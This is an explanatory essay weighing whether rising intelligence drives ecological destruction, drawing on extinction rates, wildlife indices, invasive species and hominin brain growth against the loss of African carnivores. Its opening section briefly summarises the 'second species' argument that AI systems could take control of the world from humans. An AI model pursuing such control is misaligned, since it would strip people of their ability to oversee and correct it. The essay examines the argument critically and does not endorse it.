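# Does rising intelligence go with ecological destruction, and what would that imply for AI?

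## What the question asks and how it can be measured

Humans are the most capable species on Earth, and they have driven many others extinct. Hominins, meaning humans and all extinct species closer to them than to chimpanzees, saw their brains about triple in size over roughly the last three million years. During part of that time, large animals vanished from one continent after another, and zoologists have recorded the loss of hundreds of vertebrate species since 1500. In its simplest form, the claim is that rising intelligence caused nature's decline.

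Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) take this record as a warning about what could happen to people. Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, argues that humans control the world because intelligence let them coordinate societies and deploy technology, and that they could lose control to AI systems that did these things better. Ngo calls this the "second species" argument. Joe Carlsmith (2024) summarizes it in two lines and adds that it is "very far from airtight logic". A separate inference is that AI would add to the damage humans already do to nature, through the energy and land it uses and the growth it feeds. Either harm could happen without the other, since a future AI might take control from people but spare the forests, or serve people faithfully while they clear more forest.

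### Three meanings of "intelligence"

Cognition is the ability of an individual mind to learn, reason and plan. Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* similarly describes intelligence as skill in "using generalisable cognitive skills to understand the world". But individuals also depend on cumulative culture, the knowledge and technique that people pass on and improve over generations until no individual could invent them from scratch. A child born 50,000 years ago could presumably learn to drive a bulldozer if raised today, but a modern engineer alone on a savanna could not build one. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, lists a similar objection to the second-species argument, that human dominance plausibly comes from communicating and storing information rather than from what individual humans can work out.

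Capability is a still wider concept, covering whatever a group can do to its surroundings, whether through cognition, tools, numbers, energy or organisation. AI Impacts gives the example of a calculator, which is better than any human at arithmetic but does not dominate anyone.

The answer depends on what "intelligence" means. If it means cognition, extinctions should follow changes in minds, and a wave of extinctions that came after human brains had stopped growing would need some further explanation. If it means cumulative culture, such a delay is expected, because the cognition that culture requires would have evolved long before. If it means capability, the claim is nearly true by definition, because a species that can do more to its surroundings has more ways to destroy them. But capability also includes the power to protect a forest, and people do not always do what they can. An argument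 goes wrong if it establishes the link for capability and then applies it to AI on the basis of cognition alone.

### Measures of destruction

The simplest measure is the number of species lost. The standard register is the Red List, kept by the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN). Ceballos, Ehrlich and colleagues (2015) used it in *Accelerated modern human–induced species losses* to count 338 vertebrate species extinct since 1500, or 617 including those that survive only in captivity and those that are probably extinct but unconfirmed. These are minimum figures, partly because the IUCN had assessed only 38% of fishes by then, though it had assessed every known mammal. The figures also miss most older losses. Ceballos and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 1,800 bird species disappeared from the islands of tropical Oceania in the roughly 2,000 years after people settled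 there, most of them known only from bones found in recent decades.

The list also changes for reasons other than new extinctions. In July 2026 the IUCN added six Australian mammals to its extinct category, according to Artensterben (2026), a website on vanished species. Four were species of mulgara, a small marsupial. Nobody had collected any of the four for at least 60 years, and biologists had described three of them as separate species only in 2023.

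A count of extinctions means little without the number of species observed and the time span. The extinction rate accounts for both, and biologists express it as extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY). One species-year is one species observed for one year, so 100 species over 10,000 years make up a million species-years, as do 10,000 species over 100 years.

For example, about 5,500 mammal species over 500 years make 5,500 × 500 = 2.75 million species-years. Ceballos and colleagues assume a background rate (the extinction rate before humans affected it) of 2 extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY), which would give 2 × 2.75 = 5.5 extinctions. The Red List they used had 77, 14 times as many. The 2026 edition has 96 extinct mammals, but taxonomists had also recognised more species by then, some 6,150 living and extinct, so the expected number rises to about 6.5 and the ratio is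 still only about 15.

The weak part of this calculation is the background rate of 2 E/MSY. At that rate the world would lose about one mammal species every 90 years, and at 0.1 E/MSY one every 1,800 years, so nobody can observe the background rate directly. Researchers have to infer it, and their methods give different results. Ceballos and colleagues took 1.8 E/MSY from a study of fossil mammals and deliberately rounded it up to make their test harder to pass; most earlier comparisons had used between 0.1 and 1. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* cites another fossil estimate, 0.4 E/MSY for mammals of the last 66 million years. De Vos, Joppa and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating the normal background rate of species extinction*, point out that fossils give only rough extinction dates, come mostly from hard-bodied sea animals and can usually be identified only by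 genus, not by species. They worked largely from family trees reconstructed from molecular data, and settled on about 0.1 E/MSY for plants and animals generally. Andermann, Faurby and colleagues (2020), in *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity*, modelled the extinction dates of 351 mammal species lost in the last 126,000 years. Their starting rate was even lower, 0.039 E/MSY, though species that died out and left no known fossils would make such a figure too low.

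| Background rate (E/MSY) | Origin of the rate | Expected mammal extinctions in 500 years | Recorded 77 as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ceballos and colleagues | 5.5 | 14 |
| 0.4 | fossil mammals, last 66 million years | 1.1 | 70 |
| 0.1 | De Vos and colleagues | 0.28 | 280 |
| 0.039 | Andermann and colleagues | 0.11 | about 720 |

On all of these estimates, mammals have been dying out much faster than before, but the size of the increase varies fiftyfold, nearly all of it because the studies use different background rates. They roughly agree on recent losses. The 35 mammals that Ceballos and colleagues count as extinct since 1900 work out at about 56 E/MSY, and Andermann and colleagues put the present rate at about 62. Yet Ceballos and colleagues report a 28-fold increase, while Andermann and colleagues report a 1,700-fold one. The meaning of "a thousand times the natural rate" in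 an argument about AI therefore depends on which natural rate the writer used.

Extinction is also a late signal. A species can lose nearly all its members without being extinct, so *Circling the drain* treats the disappearance of local populations as the heart of the crisis. Measures of abundance are meant to detect these losses. The best known, the Living Planet Index, shows an average decline of 73% between 1970 and 2022 across 35,803 populations of vertebrates. Ritchie (2026), in *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations*, explains that people easily misread this figure as the share of animals or species that have gone. Half of the populations fell, 43% rose and 7% held steady.

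The reason is that the index uses a geometric mean. Suppose one population drops from 100 animals to 1 while another grows from 100 to 150. The total falls from 200 to 151, a loss of about a quarter. The geometric mean of the two ratios is √(0.01 × 1.5), or about 0.12, which is an average decline of 88%. (The real index also weights its populations.) A few collapses can therefore move the index a long way, so it is reasonably good at showing that some populations are collapsing but a poor estimate of how much wildlife is left. Biomass, the total weight of living things, comes closer to measuring how much is left, though it is biased toward large animals, since one elephant outweighs a great many mice.

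The last measure concerns the food supply of other species. Plants fix carbon as they grow, and ecologists call the yearly amount net primary production. Krausmann, Erb and colleagues (2013), in *Global human appropriation of net primary production doubled in the 20th century*, calculate human appropriation of net primary production (HANPP) by adding what people harvest, graze or burn to the growth that is missing because a field or a road has replaced the natural vegetation. If a forest would have produced 100 units, the wheat field in its place produces 80, and the farmer takes 50 of those, then HANPP is 20 + 50 = 70, and 30 units remain for all other life on that land. Worldwide, HANPP rose from 13% of potential growth in 1910 to 25% in 2005.

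HANPP measures pressure, so it may fall within a few years when people abandon farmland, whereas extinction is permanent. A claim that destruction is rising or slowing can therefore be true by one of these measures and false by another.

### From minds to lost species

To ask what cognition did, one needs a picture of how it could have done anything. The following chain is a simplification, but most writers on the subject assume something like it:

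cognition → culture → technology → population and energy use → hunting and land conversion → lost species

Minds that learn well can build up a culture. Culture yields technology, from spears to fertiliser, and technology feeds more people and gives each person more energy to use. More people with more energy hunt more animals and clear more land. Some steps can be skipped. A better spear, for example, kills more animals even if the number of hunters stays the same. The later steps are the best documented. *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis* traces them over the last 70 years, from a growing population, through expanding cropland and rising use of energy, water and fertiliser, to habitat loss and extinction.

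Institutions are the rules, laws, markets and customs that determine what people are allowed or paid to do, and they act on the last steps. They can forbid a hunt or subsidise a clearance. *Economic factors underlying biodiversity loss* calls the conversion of land a symptom and the mismanagement of natural assets the underlying fault. Figures from Krausmann and colleagues show how much institutions can matter. After the Communist system and its farming collapsed in the former Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, HANPP there fell from 22% to 16% without people becoming any less intelligent.

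A confounder is a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the supposed effect, so the two can be correlated even if neither causes the other. Climate is the obvious candidate here. If a drying climate favoured larger brains in hominins and separately killed off animals that needed forest, brain size and extinctions would rise together even if hominins had no effect on those animals. Researchers can control for climate by comparing periods or places with similar climates and checking whether brain size and extinctions still rise together.

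A mediator is a step through which a cause produces its effect. Population and energy use are mediators between intelligence and ecological destruction, so controlling for them removes the part of the effect that passes through them. Imagine tribes whose cognition is scored 1 or 2. Each point of cognition lets a tribe feed 500 more people, and every 500 people wipe out one species. A tribe that scores 1 typically has 500 members and destroys one species, while a tribe that scores 2 has 1,000 members and destroys two. Now suppose a researcher controls for population by comparing only tribes of equal size, which is possible because floods and good harvests have changed the size of a few tribes. Tribes of 1,000 destroy two species whatever their score, so the comparison shows no effect of cognition, even though cognition caused the whole difference between the typical tribes.

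The researcher has found that cognition has no effect except through population size. This matters especially for AI, which might have the cognition without a growing population to feed, but it is not evidence that cognition was harmless in the human case. There is also no safe rule about which factors to hold fixed. More people probably means more inventors, so population also influences technology. In a study of technology's effect on wildlife, population is then partly a confounder and partly a mediator, and no single adjustment isolates the effect.

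### Why rising series correlate

Long-run trends are weak evidence of a link between intelligence and ecological destruction. Brain size, tools, population, energy use and extinctions have all gone up over the long run, and any two quantities that rise over time will correlate, whether or not they are related. If two quantities follow the straight lines x = a + bt and y = c + dt, where t is the year and b and d are both positive, their correlation is exactly 1, the highest possible value, whatever the other numbers are. Real data fluctuate, but over a long enough period the trend outweighs the fluctuations. During the twentieth century, average scores on intelligence tests rose in many countries, and so did HANPP. The two would correlate strongly, but that would not show that better test scores caused land to be cleared.

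Better studies run into the same problem. Andermann and colleagues tested how well different histories reproduce the decline in mammal species over 126,000 years. A model driven by human population matched the record with 96% accuracy, and one driven by the area of land that humans occupied matched it with 97%. A model driven by global temperature reached only 64%, slightly above the 59% for a constant extinction rate. Temperature went up and down while the losses mounted, which counts heavily against it as the main driver. The results do much less to show which human factor was responsible. Population and occupied land did about equally well, and the most accurate model, at 98%, included no cause, only a few increases in the extinction rate timed to fit the data. If anyone could compile a series for accumulated knowledge or energy use, it might well score as high.

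One approach is to compare regions that people reached at different times. Andermann and colleagues estimate that the extinction rate jumped in Australia between 65,000 and 44,000 years ago and in North America between 21,000 and 11,000 years ago, both at about the time people arrived. For Africa, where humans had always lived, the best-supported model has no jump. A worldwide trend would not produce this pattern by itself. The pattern ties the losses to the arrival of people, but their intelligence, tools and growing numbers arrived together, so arrival dates cannot separate the effects of each.

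## Whether more intelligent species destroy more, across all life

Nonhuman species have different combinations of intelligence, tools and large numbers, and some have none of them, so comparing these species might show the effect of intelligence alone. If intelligence is what makes a species destructive, the most intelligent species should do the most damage.

### Destruction without a brain

Bacteria were probably responsible for the most drastic change any organism has made to the planet. Cyanobacteria, which live by photosynthesis, split water to get hydrogen and release the oxygen as waste. For a long time, volcanic gases and iron dissolved in the sea absorbed that oxygen. About 2.4 billion years ago, more oxygen was produced than they could absorb, and it began to collect in the air. It was toxic to many of the microbes then alive, and it may have brought on a long ice age by destroying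 methane, which had helped keep the Earth warm. It is plausible that this was the first mass extinction, as popular accounts often say, but nobody has counted the losses because microbes leave few identifiable fossils.

Land plants may have done something similar on a smaller scale. During the Devonian period, which ended 359 million years ago, they evolved from ankle-high sprigs into forests with deep roots. According to one well-known hypothesis, the roots broke up rock and released phosphorus and other nutrients, which rivers washed into the sea. The nutrients fed algal blooms, and microbes decomposing the dead algae used up the oxygen in the water, suffocating many sea animals, including many reef-builders. Black shales, rocks that form in water without oxygen, fit this account. But volcanic eruptions may also have contributed, and the forests spread gradually while the extinctions came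 in bursts, so it is uncertain how much the plants contributed.

These changes took millions of years, but a fungus has done great harm within a human lifetime. The chytrid fungus (*Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*) grows in the skin of frogs and other amphibians, which need their skin to take up water and salts. *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity* (Scheele et al., 2019), the first global count of the damage, linked chytrid disease to declines in at least 501 species, 90 of them presumed extinct. Another 124 had lost more than 90% of their numbers, according to National Geographic's *Amphibian 'apocalypse' caused by most destructive pathogen ever*.

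Other amphibian biologists dispute the count. The declines peaked in the 1980s and nobody described the disease until 1998, so researchers have had to reconstruct many cases. *Examining the Evidence for Chytridiomycosis in Threatened Amphibian Species* (2011) had already found confirmed disease in only 15% of the 421 species that the Red List described as threatened by it. In a *Comment* on the global count, Lambert, Womack and colleagues (2020) tried to reproduce its evidence ratings from the same data. More than half of the ratings changed, and many fell from several lines of evidence to expert opinion alone. Lambert and colleagues concluded that how many species the disease has affected "remains a critical unanswered question". Scheele, Garner and colleagues (2020), in their *Response*, called this assessment too narrow and stood by the figure of 501.

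The dispute is more about the size of the toll than about whether the fungus kills amphibians. *Ongoing declines for the world's amphibians in the face of emerging threats* (2023), the report of the second global amphibian assessment, identifies the disease as the most likely cause of many declines that were unexplained in 2004. The count of 90 presumed extinctions is less certain. *Moving Beyond the Host* describes a Costa Rican frog that vanished in the late 1990s, about when the fungus arrived, and that the Red List then classed as possibly extinct. Six years after it disappeared, biologists found it breeding in large numbers despite the fungus. Even half the count would be an enormous toll for an organism with no nerve cells.

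Animals with very small brains can be just as destructive. People released the predatory rosy wolfsnail (*Euglandina rosea*) across the South Pacific to control the giant African land snail, which they had also introduced. It attacked native snails instead. *Alien versus native species as drivers of recent extinctions* (Blackburn et al., 2019) reports that it probably wiped out at least 134 native snail species. On Guam, the brown tree snake eliminated more than half of the native bird and lizard species and two of the three native bat species.

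### Introduced animals and the people who carried them

Blackburn and colleagues also counted how often the Red List lists alien species as a cause of extinction. Of 782 animal species that were extinct or survived only in captivity, alien species were a listed cause for 261, or 33%. Hunting and harvesting came second, at 19%. Native species were a listed cause for only 21, and never the sole cause. The true share for alien species may be higher, because the Red List gives no cause for almost half of the extinct plants and animals. Their share is also spread very unevenly among alien species. If the 261 include all 134 snails, one alien species of snail contributed to about half of them.

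Humans introduced the alien species involved in these 261 extinctions, though, so the extinctions are not examples of destruction without intelligence. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* (Pyšek, Hulme and colleagues, 2020) defines alien species as those that human actions brought to a region, on purpose or by accident. The snail killed its prey, but it could not have crossed the Pacific without people. People also spread the chytrid fungus, unwittingly. Of the cases so far, only the cyanobacteria and the Devonian plants did not involve humans.

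Human transport can also be a confounder. People take cats to new places on purpose and rats by accident. If the animals that travel well with people have larger or smaller brains than other animals, brain size will correlate with extinctions for that reason alone.

Even among introduced mammals, the species that do the most damage are not the ones with the largest brains. A 2016 global study by Tim Doherty and colleagues, which they summarised in The Conversation's *Invasive predators are eating the world's animals to extinction*, linked invasive mammal predators to the loss of 87 bird, 45 mammal and 10 reptile species, 58% of recent extinctions in those groups. Cats contributed to 63 extinctions and rodents to 75, with some extinctions counted in both totals. The list of harmful predators included two primates, but neither was among those that threatened the most species.

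The same animal also does more harm in some places than in others. Lockwood and Huck (2025) explain in *A Global Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Methods Used to Evaluate Predation* that European prey evolved alongside wildcats and weasels, so they are probably better at avoiding cats or at breeding fast enough to make up the losses. Many island animals had never met such a predator before cats arrived. *A global synthesis and assessment of free-ranging domestic cat diet* found that cats eat three times as many species of conservation concern on islands as on continents.

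McCreless, Huff and colleagues (2016), in *Past and estimated future impact of invasive alien mammals*, studied 2,656 island populations of threatened or extinct vertebrates, a quarter of which had disappeared since 1500. Of twelve groups of introduced mammals, four mattered most: rats, cats, pigs, and the weasel family together with mongooses. But the risk also depended on rainfall, island size, the presence of people and whether the native animals could fly. Rats did more damage to some kinds of animal on small islands than on large ones, even though rats on small islands are presumably no more intelligent.

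### Australia's lost mammals

Australia has lost at least 40 mammal species since Europeans began settling there in 1788, more than a third of the world's modern mammal extinctions. Most specialists blame cats and foxes. Wallach and Lundgren (2025), in *Review of evidence that foxes and cats cause extinctions of Australia's endemic mammals*, argue that this consensus rests on expert opinion rather than data.

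Wallach and Lundgren first compared the date of each lost population's last record with the date the predators arrived in that area. Where experts had blamed foxes, 44% of the records did not confirm that the population was still there after foxes arrived. The figure for cats was 20%, though nearly all of those records were uncertain and only about 1% clearly predated the cats' arrival. They then looked for field studies with data on the numbers of both predator and prey. For more than three quarters of the species that experts consider threatened by foxes or cats, they found no such study supporting the claim. Finally, they combined 45 sets of such data and found that threatened mammals were scarcer where foxes were common, but found no such pattern for cats.

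Woinarski, Legge and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Causes of an Extinction Catastrophe*, reject all of this. They point out that a species could live on unseen for decades after its last record, because naturalists seldom visited the Australian deserts. They reanalysed the same dates and found that the last records fell, on average, 41 years after cats arrived. Only two populations seemed to vanish before cats arrived, and the records for both were undated bones to which Wallach and Lundgren had assigned the dates 1788 and 1789. For foxes the average was only 4 years, with a margin of error that includes zero. They argue that the correlation may be missing because cats and their prey both multiply after rain, which can hide the harm that cats do, and because the most vulnerable species are no longer there to count.

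The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, since sheep, rabbits and new patterns of burning spread across Australia in the same century as cats. Woinarski and colleagues have a better argument, which is that some mammals died out on the mainland but survived on islands without cats or foxes. Those islands may have escaped other changes too, so the best test is probably reintroduction. Reintroduced mammals tend to survive where conservationists have removed or fenced out the predators, and reintroductions elsewhere tend to fail. Cats and foxes therefore very probably contributed to many of the losses, although Wallach and Lundgren are right that good data are missing for most individual species. The dispute continues, and the Biodiversity Council, an Australian expert body, warned in its *Statement on cat impacts* (2026) that playing down the threat puts more wildlife at risk.

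Neither answer would lend much support to the idea that intelligence causes destruction. Even if cats wiped out every one of these species, the animals had evolved without cats, and nothing in the dispute suggests that more intelligent cats would have killed more.

### Brain size and success in new places

To compare many species, biologists usually use relative brain size, an animal's brain size compared with what is usual for its body size, as a stand-in for intelligence. *Smart Moves* (Amiel, Tingley and Shine, 2011) used this measure to study 561 introductions of amphibians and reptiles. Species with relatively large brains were more likely to form lasting populations in six of the world's seven biogeographic regions. Earlier studies had found the same tendency in birds and mammals.

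In three of the six regions, the results were also compatible with no effect. One of those three had only one recorded failure to compare with the successes, and another had only two. In Australasia the smaller-brained species did better, perhaps because food is scarce there and brains use a lot of energy. Amiel and colleagues also caution that larger-brained species may have an advantage because of better senses or better control of movement, rather than intelligence.

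Other studies find no advantage for bigger brains. Cities are also new environments for birds. Dale, Lifjeld and Rowe (2015) surveyed 93 parks and other green spaces in Oslo for *Commonness and ecology, but not bigger brains, predict urban living in birds*. The birds living there were mostly species that were common in the surrounding countryside and could find suitable habitat and nest sites in the city. Relative brain size had no significant effect in Oslo or in six other European cities. Species may be common in the countryside for reasons unrelated to cities, so a study that ignores how common they are there could easily attribute their presence in cities to the wrong trait.

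Sayol, Downing and colleagues (2018), in *Predictable evolution towards larger brains in birds colonizing oceanic islands*, compared 1,931 bird species and found that those on oceanic islands tend to have larger brains than their mainland relatives. But when they reconstructed the ancestors, the birds that had colonised islands did not have detectably larger brains than those that had stayed behind, so the larger brains evolved after the birds arrived. Anyone who looked only at living species could have wrongly concluded that larger brains had helped birds colonise islands.

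All of these studies measure whether a species can live somewhere. Whether it exterminates anything there is a separate matter. Ecologists sometimes break down the impact of an alien species like this:

impact = range × abundance × effect per individual

A large brain might extend a species' range without changing the other two terms. Suppose people release a clever parrot and a dull snail in 100 places each. The parrot establishes itself in 60 of them and destroys one native species for every ten places it settles. The snail establishes itself in only 20, but destroys three native species in each. The parrot establishes itself three times as often as the snail, but destroys 6 species to the snail's 60.

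In *Comparing determinants of alien bird impacts across two continents*, Evans, Kumschick and colleagues (2014) scored the environmental and economic damage from 27 alien birds in Australia and compared it with scores for 26 in Europe. The only trait that went with harm on both continents was the number of habitats a species can use. Place mattered a great deal here too. The common myna, a relative of the starling, scored 27 out of 60 in Australia and 3 in Europe. They did not test brain size, but it could still have an indirect influence, because Sayol and colleagues cite evidence that generalists tend to have larger brains. None of these studies tests the link directly by ranking introduced species by brain size and counting the extinctions each has caused.

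### Large brains and survival

There is better evidence that a large brain helps a species avoid extinction. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) compared the braincases of 50 mammal species that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago with those of 291 living species. At the same body size, the living species had brains 83% larger on average. The gap shrank to 53% when the analysis accounted for differences between broad groups, such as carnivores and primates, and to 14% when it accounted for how all the species are related.

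The figures differ so much because some small-brained groups, such as the ground sloths and the armoured glyptodonts, lost nearly all their large members. Close relatives share many traits besides brain size, and any of these could have caused their extinction, so 14% is the most cautious estimate. Body size predicted survival better than brain size did. It accounted for 81% of the variation in which species survived, and adding brain size raised this to 84%.

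The study compared the brain sizes of possible victims of extinction, so it does not show that larger-brained species do more harm. Elephants survived and the smaller-brained American mastodon did not, but nobody thinks elephants killed off the mastodons. The result does mean that the species still alive will tend to be the larger-brained ones, even if none of them helped cause the extinctions.

As far as anyone knows, many of the largest-brained animals have never driven another species extinct. The sperm whale has the largest brain of any animal, about six times the weight of a human one. Elephants change the landscape considerably by knocking down trees, digging for water and spreading seeds, but other species have lived with these changes for millions of years and some depend on them. New Caledonian crows make tools. Hawaiian crows can too, but they disappeared from the wild in 2002 and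 survived only in captivity. The Red List classes every great ape except humans as endangered or critically endangered.

The chimpanzees at Ngogo in Uganda are a partial exception. Their unusually large community hunted red colobus monkeys so heavily that the monkeys' numbers collapsed, though only locally.

Slow breeding probably helps explain these small tolls. Large brains take a long time to develop, and Sayol and colleagues note that biologists consider a slow life history a prerequisite for evolving them. An orangutan typically has one infant every seven or eight years, while a rat can have several litters in a single year. In the equation above, a large brain may increase the effect per individual, but it tends to come with low abundance. Humans also breed slowly compared with most mammals, but they number more than eight billion, far more than any other large-brained species.

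### What comparisons between species can settle

Intelligence is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for mass destruction. Bacteria and the chytrid fungus have caused it without intelligence, while orangutans and whales are intelligent and have not. Intelligence could still have been a major cause of the damage humans have done, just as smoking causes most cases of lung cancer despite being neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

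The bigger difficulty is that no other living species has cumulative culture on anything like the human scale. Intelligence may do little ecological harm until it is high enough to support such a culture, and a great deal after that. If so, even a careful comparison of frogs, crows and whales would show no trend, and it would be a poor guide to what happens above that threshold.

If there is such a threshold, humans are the only living species to have crossed it, and they differ from chimpanzees in many ways, including their hands, language and readiness to cooperate with strangers. Comparing living animals therefore cannot show which of these differences mattered. Extinct hominins are more useful, because their brains grew step by step over millions of years, and fossils show when the animals living alongside them disappeared.

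## Brain growth in early hominins and the loss of African carnivores

Hominin brains grew from less than 500 cm³ about four million years ago to around 1,500 cm³ by the middle of the Pleistocene, the epoch that ran from 2.58 million to about 11,700 years ago. If cognition is what made hominins destructive, other animals should have died out faster as those brains grew. East Africa is a good place to look, because hominins lived there the whole time and palaeontologists know its fossil carnivores well. (Carnivores in this sense are the order of mammals that includes cats, dogs, hyenas and bears, some of which eat mostly plants.)

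### A narrower range of predators

East Africa now has six carnivores heavier than about 21 kg: the lion, leopard, cheetah, spotted hyena, striped hyena and African wild dog. Between 3.5 and 3 million years ago it had at least 19, including sabertooth cats and bears. Ecologists use this threshold because smaller carnivores mostly hunt prey no more than half their own weight, while larger ones hunt animals about as heavy as themselves.

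Werdelin and Lewis (2013), in *Temporal Change in Functional Richness and Evenness*, measured how varied these animals were. They scored each species on 16 features of its teeth, which reflect its diet, and used a statistical method to place them all on a two-dimensional map, where species with similar teeth are close together. Their measure of variety, called functional richness, is the area that encloses all the species on the map, and it fell by nearly 99%.

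| Million years ago | Large carnivore species | Functional richness (area on the map) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5–3 | 19 | 0.315 |
| 3–2.5 | 17 | 0.211 |
| 2.5–2 | 15 | 0.238 |
| 2–1.5 | 15 | 0.124 |
| today | 6 | 0.005 |

The number of species fell much less, by about two thirds. The area depends only on the species at the edge of the map. If four species are at the corners of a square and fifteen are clustered in the middle, losing the four removes about a fifth of the species but nearly all of the area.

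Large omnivores disappeared first, before 2 million years ago. Specialised meat-eaters such as the sabertooths followed, probably nearer 1.5 million years ago. Werdelin and Lewis think this order fits the change in hominin diet from mostly plants to a mixture and then to more meat, since hominins would have competed with omnivores first. They concede that a drying climate explains the early losses equally well, because omnivores and fish-eaters would have suffered as forests and lakes shrank.

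Werdelin and Lewis find climate a less convincing explanation for the later losses. Many plant-eating species appeared or disappeared after the climate became drier about 2.8 million years ago, but carnivore species changed least between 3 and 2.1 million years ago. If the drier climate killed off the carnivores through its effect on their prey, it took hundreds of thousands of years, which Werdelin and Lewis consider too long. In Scientific American's *Rise of Humans 2 Million Years Ago Doomed Large Carnivores*, René Bobe, an expert on the region's fossil mammals, accepts that the decline is real but considers its cause less certain.

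### Fitting extinction rates to brain size

Werdelin later joined a team that tested the idea statistically. Faurby, Silvestro and colleagues (2020), in *Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa*, used 279 fossil occurrences of 88 carnivore species from the last four million years. Only nine of those species still live in the region.

The team first had to estimate when each species died out, which is usually some time after its last known fossil. Their program, PyRate, does this by estimating how often species leave fossils that people find. Suppose a living species yields one find every 100,000 years on average. The chance of a 500,000-year gap in its record is then e⁻⁵, or less than 1%, so a gap of that length almost certainly means extinction. If it yields one find every million years, the chance is e⁻⁰·⁵, or 61%, so the same gap is only weak evidence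 of extinction. The dates of fossil sites are also uncertain, so the team ran the analysis 100 times, each time giving the fossils random ages within the possible range for their site.

They then let the extinction rate depend on one factor at a time. In the simplest version for brain size,

extinction rate at time t = a + b × (average hominin brain volume at time t)

where the program estimates a and b from the fossils. If b is zero, brain size makes no difference. Other versions replaced brain volume with temperature, rainfall, water deficit or forest cover. A further set of models contained no cause at all and simply let the rate jump at whatever dates suited the data.

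The team compared the models using Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one model divided by their probability under another. Suppose a coin lands heads eight times out of ten. The probability of that result is 4.4% for a fair coin and 30% for a coin weighted to land heads 80% of the time. The Bayes factor in favour of the weighted coin is 30 / 4.4, or about 7, so someone who had thought the two equally likely should now favour the weighted coin by 7 to 1. When a model has unknown quantities such as a and b, the calculation averages over their possible values, which penalises a model flexible enough to fit almost anything. A large Bayes factor means that one model accounts for the data better than the other, but both may still be wrong.

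For large carnivores, the extinction rate rose steeply over the four million years, and the models with brain size and with forest cover fitted best. Faurby and colleagues report that these two models beat those with temperature or rainfall by log Bayes factors of more than 10, and those with unexplained jumps by 4.38 to 6.1. If these are natural logarithms, the second range means odds of roughly 80 to 1 up to 450 to 1. Some fossil studies report twice the natural logarithm, and if this one does too, the odds would be between 9 to 1 and 21 to 1. For small carnivores, a constant extinction rate fitted about as well as any other model.

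But forests shrank as brains grew. The two series have an R² of 0.87, meaning that a straight-line fit on one accounts for 87% of the variation in the other. Faurby and colleagues say the fossils alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations. Each model also included only one factor, so none tested whether brain size explained anything beyond what forest cover explained. Other steady trends might have fitted equally well.

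### Brains or forests

To separate the two explanations, Faurby and colleagues divided present-day Africa into squares of about 9,000 km² and calculated the share of carnivore species in each square that weigh more than 21 kg. They compared this share with rainfall, temperature, forest cover and the human footprint, an index of pressures such as farmland, roads and population density. Large carnivores made up a smaller share of species where the human footprint was heavier and where more rain fell. Forest cover had a weak effect that was negative by one statistical method and positive by the other.

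They then applied these relationships to the climate and vegetation of the last four million years. The predicted share of large carnivores changed by about one percentage point at most, while the share in the fossil record fell steadily. They also point out that the region's past climates all lie within the range found in Africa today, but that it once had a greater variety of large carnivores than anywhere in Africa has now.

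This is a reasonable argument against a simple climate explanation, but the modern map includes only species that survived, so it can't show how a bear or a giant otter would have coped with the loss of forests and lakes. Atmospheric carbon dioxide also fell everywhere during the period, so no place in Africa today preserves the older conditions. The estimated effect of the human footprint shrank by two thirds when the analysis accounted for the similarity of neighbouring squares.

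The bigger problem is that the map doesn't measure brain size. People in the emptiest parts of Africa have the same brains as people in the busiest, but their numbers and what they have built differ. The comparison is therefore evidence that farms, roads and crowds harm large carnivores, not that cognition does.

The other test uses North America, where forests also shrank but no hominins lived until very late. Large species made up 34–37% of the carnivores there before the Pleistocene and 42–43% during it, so shrinking forests do not always reduce the share of large carnivores. But the test compares only two continents, with different animals, and the share depends on how quickly new species appear as well as how quickly old ones die out. In East Africa, according to Werdelin and Lewis, few new carnivore species appeared after the early part of the record.

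Eurasia is probably a better comparison, because hominins arrived there partway through, about two million years ago. *No evidence that hominin dispersal across Eurasia was part of a wider turnover* (Sun, de la Torre and Bibi, 2026) compares large-mammal communities across Africa and Eurasia over ten million years. It sorts the animals by size, diet and way of moving, and finds no significant change in the mix when hominins arrived. The analysis covers genera instead of species and would probably miss the loss of a few predators. Still, *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* reports that sabertooths vanished from Africa in the Early Pleistocene but became rare or extinct in Eurasia only in the Middle Pleistocene, after 780,000 years ago. So sabertooths and hominins were both in Eurasia for about a million years.

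Someone defending the hominin explanation could answer that early hominins were thinly spread in Eurasia. Werdelin and Lewis mention studies suggesting that carnivore extinctions in Europe picked up about half a million years ago, around the time hominins first settled long-term beyond Spain and Portugal. This answer would preserve the idea that hominins harmed carnivores, but the harm would then depend on their numbers as well as their brains.

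### Stealing from predators

Faurby and colleagues suggest that hominins began by stealing food that other animals had caught, which ecologists call kleptoparasitism. In this way, even an ape with a brain little bigger than a chimpanzee's could have harmed sabertooths. Hominins would not have needed weapons good enough to kill large prey, since a group waving thorny branches might have driven a predator off its kill. People in Cameroon have taken meat from lions in recent times.

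Theft would also explain why small carnivores escaped the decline. They live on many small prey and eat each one quickly, which leaves little to steal. A large carnivore depends on a few successful hunts, so each stolen carcass is a large loss. Hominins could have had this effect without eating mostly meat. American black bears get the vast majority of their calories from plants, but in some regions they are the most important mammal predators because there are so many of them. If better cognition helped hominins find more kinds of food and avoid being eaten, their numbers and the total amount of meat they took could both have risen.

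The predators may already have been competing hard for food. *Palaeoecology of the Pliocene large carnivore guild at Hadar* (2025) analyzed chemical traces in fossils from an Ethiopian site and found that some of the large carnivores there overlapped considerably in diet. Hominins could have mattered as one more competitor in such a community, though the same carnivores probably also ate them.

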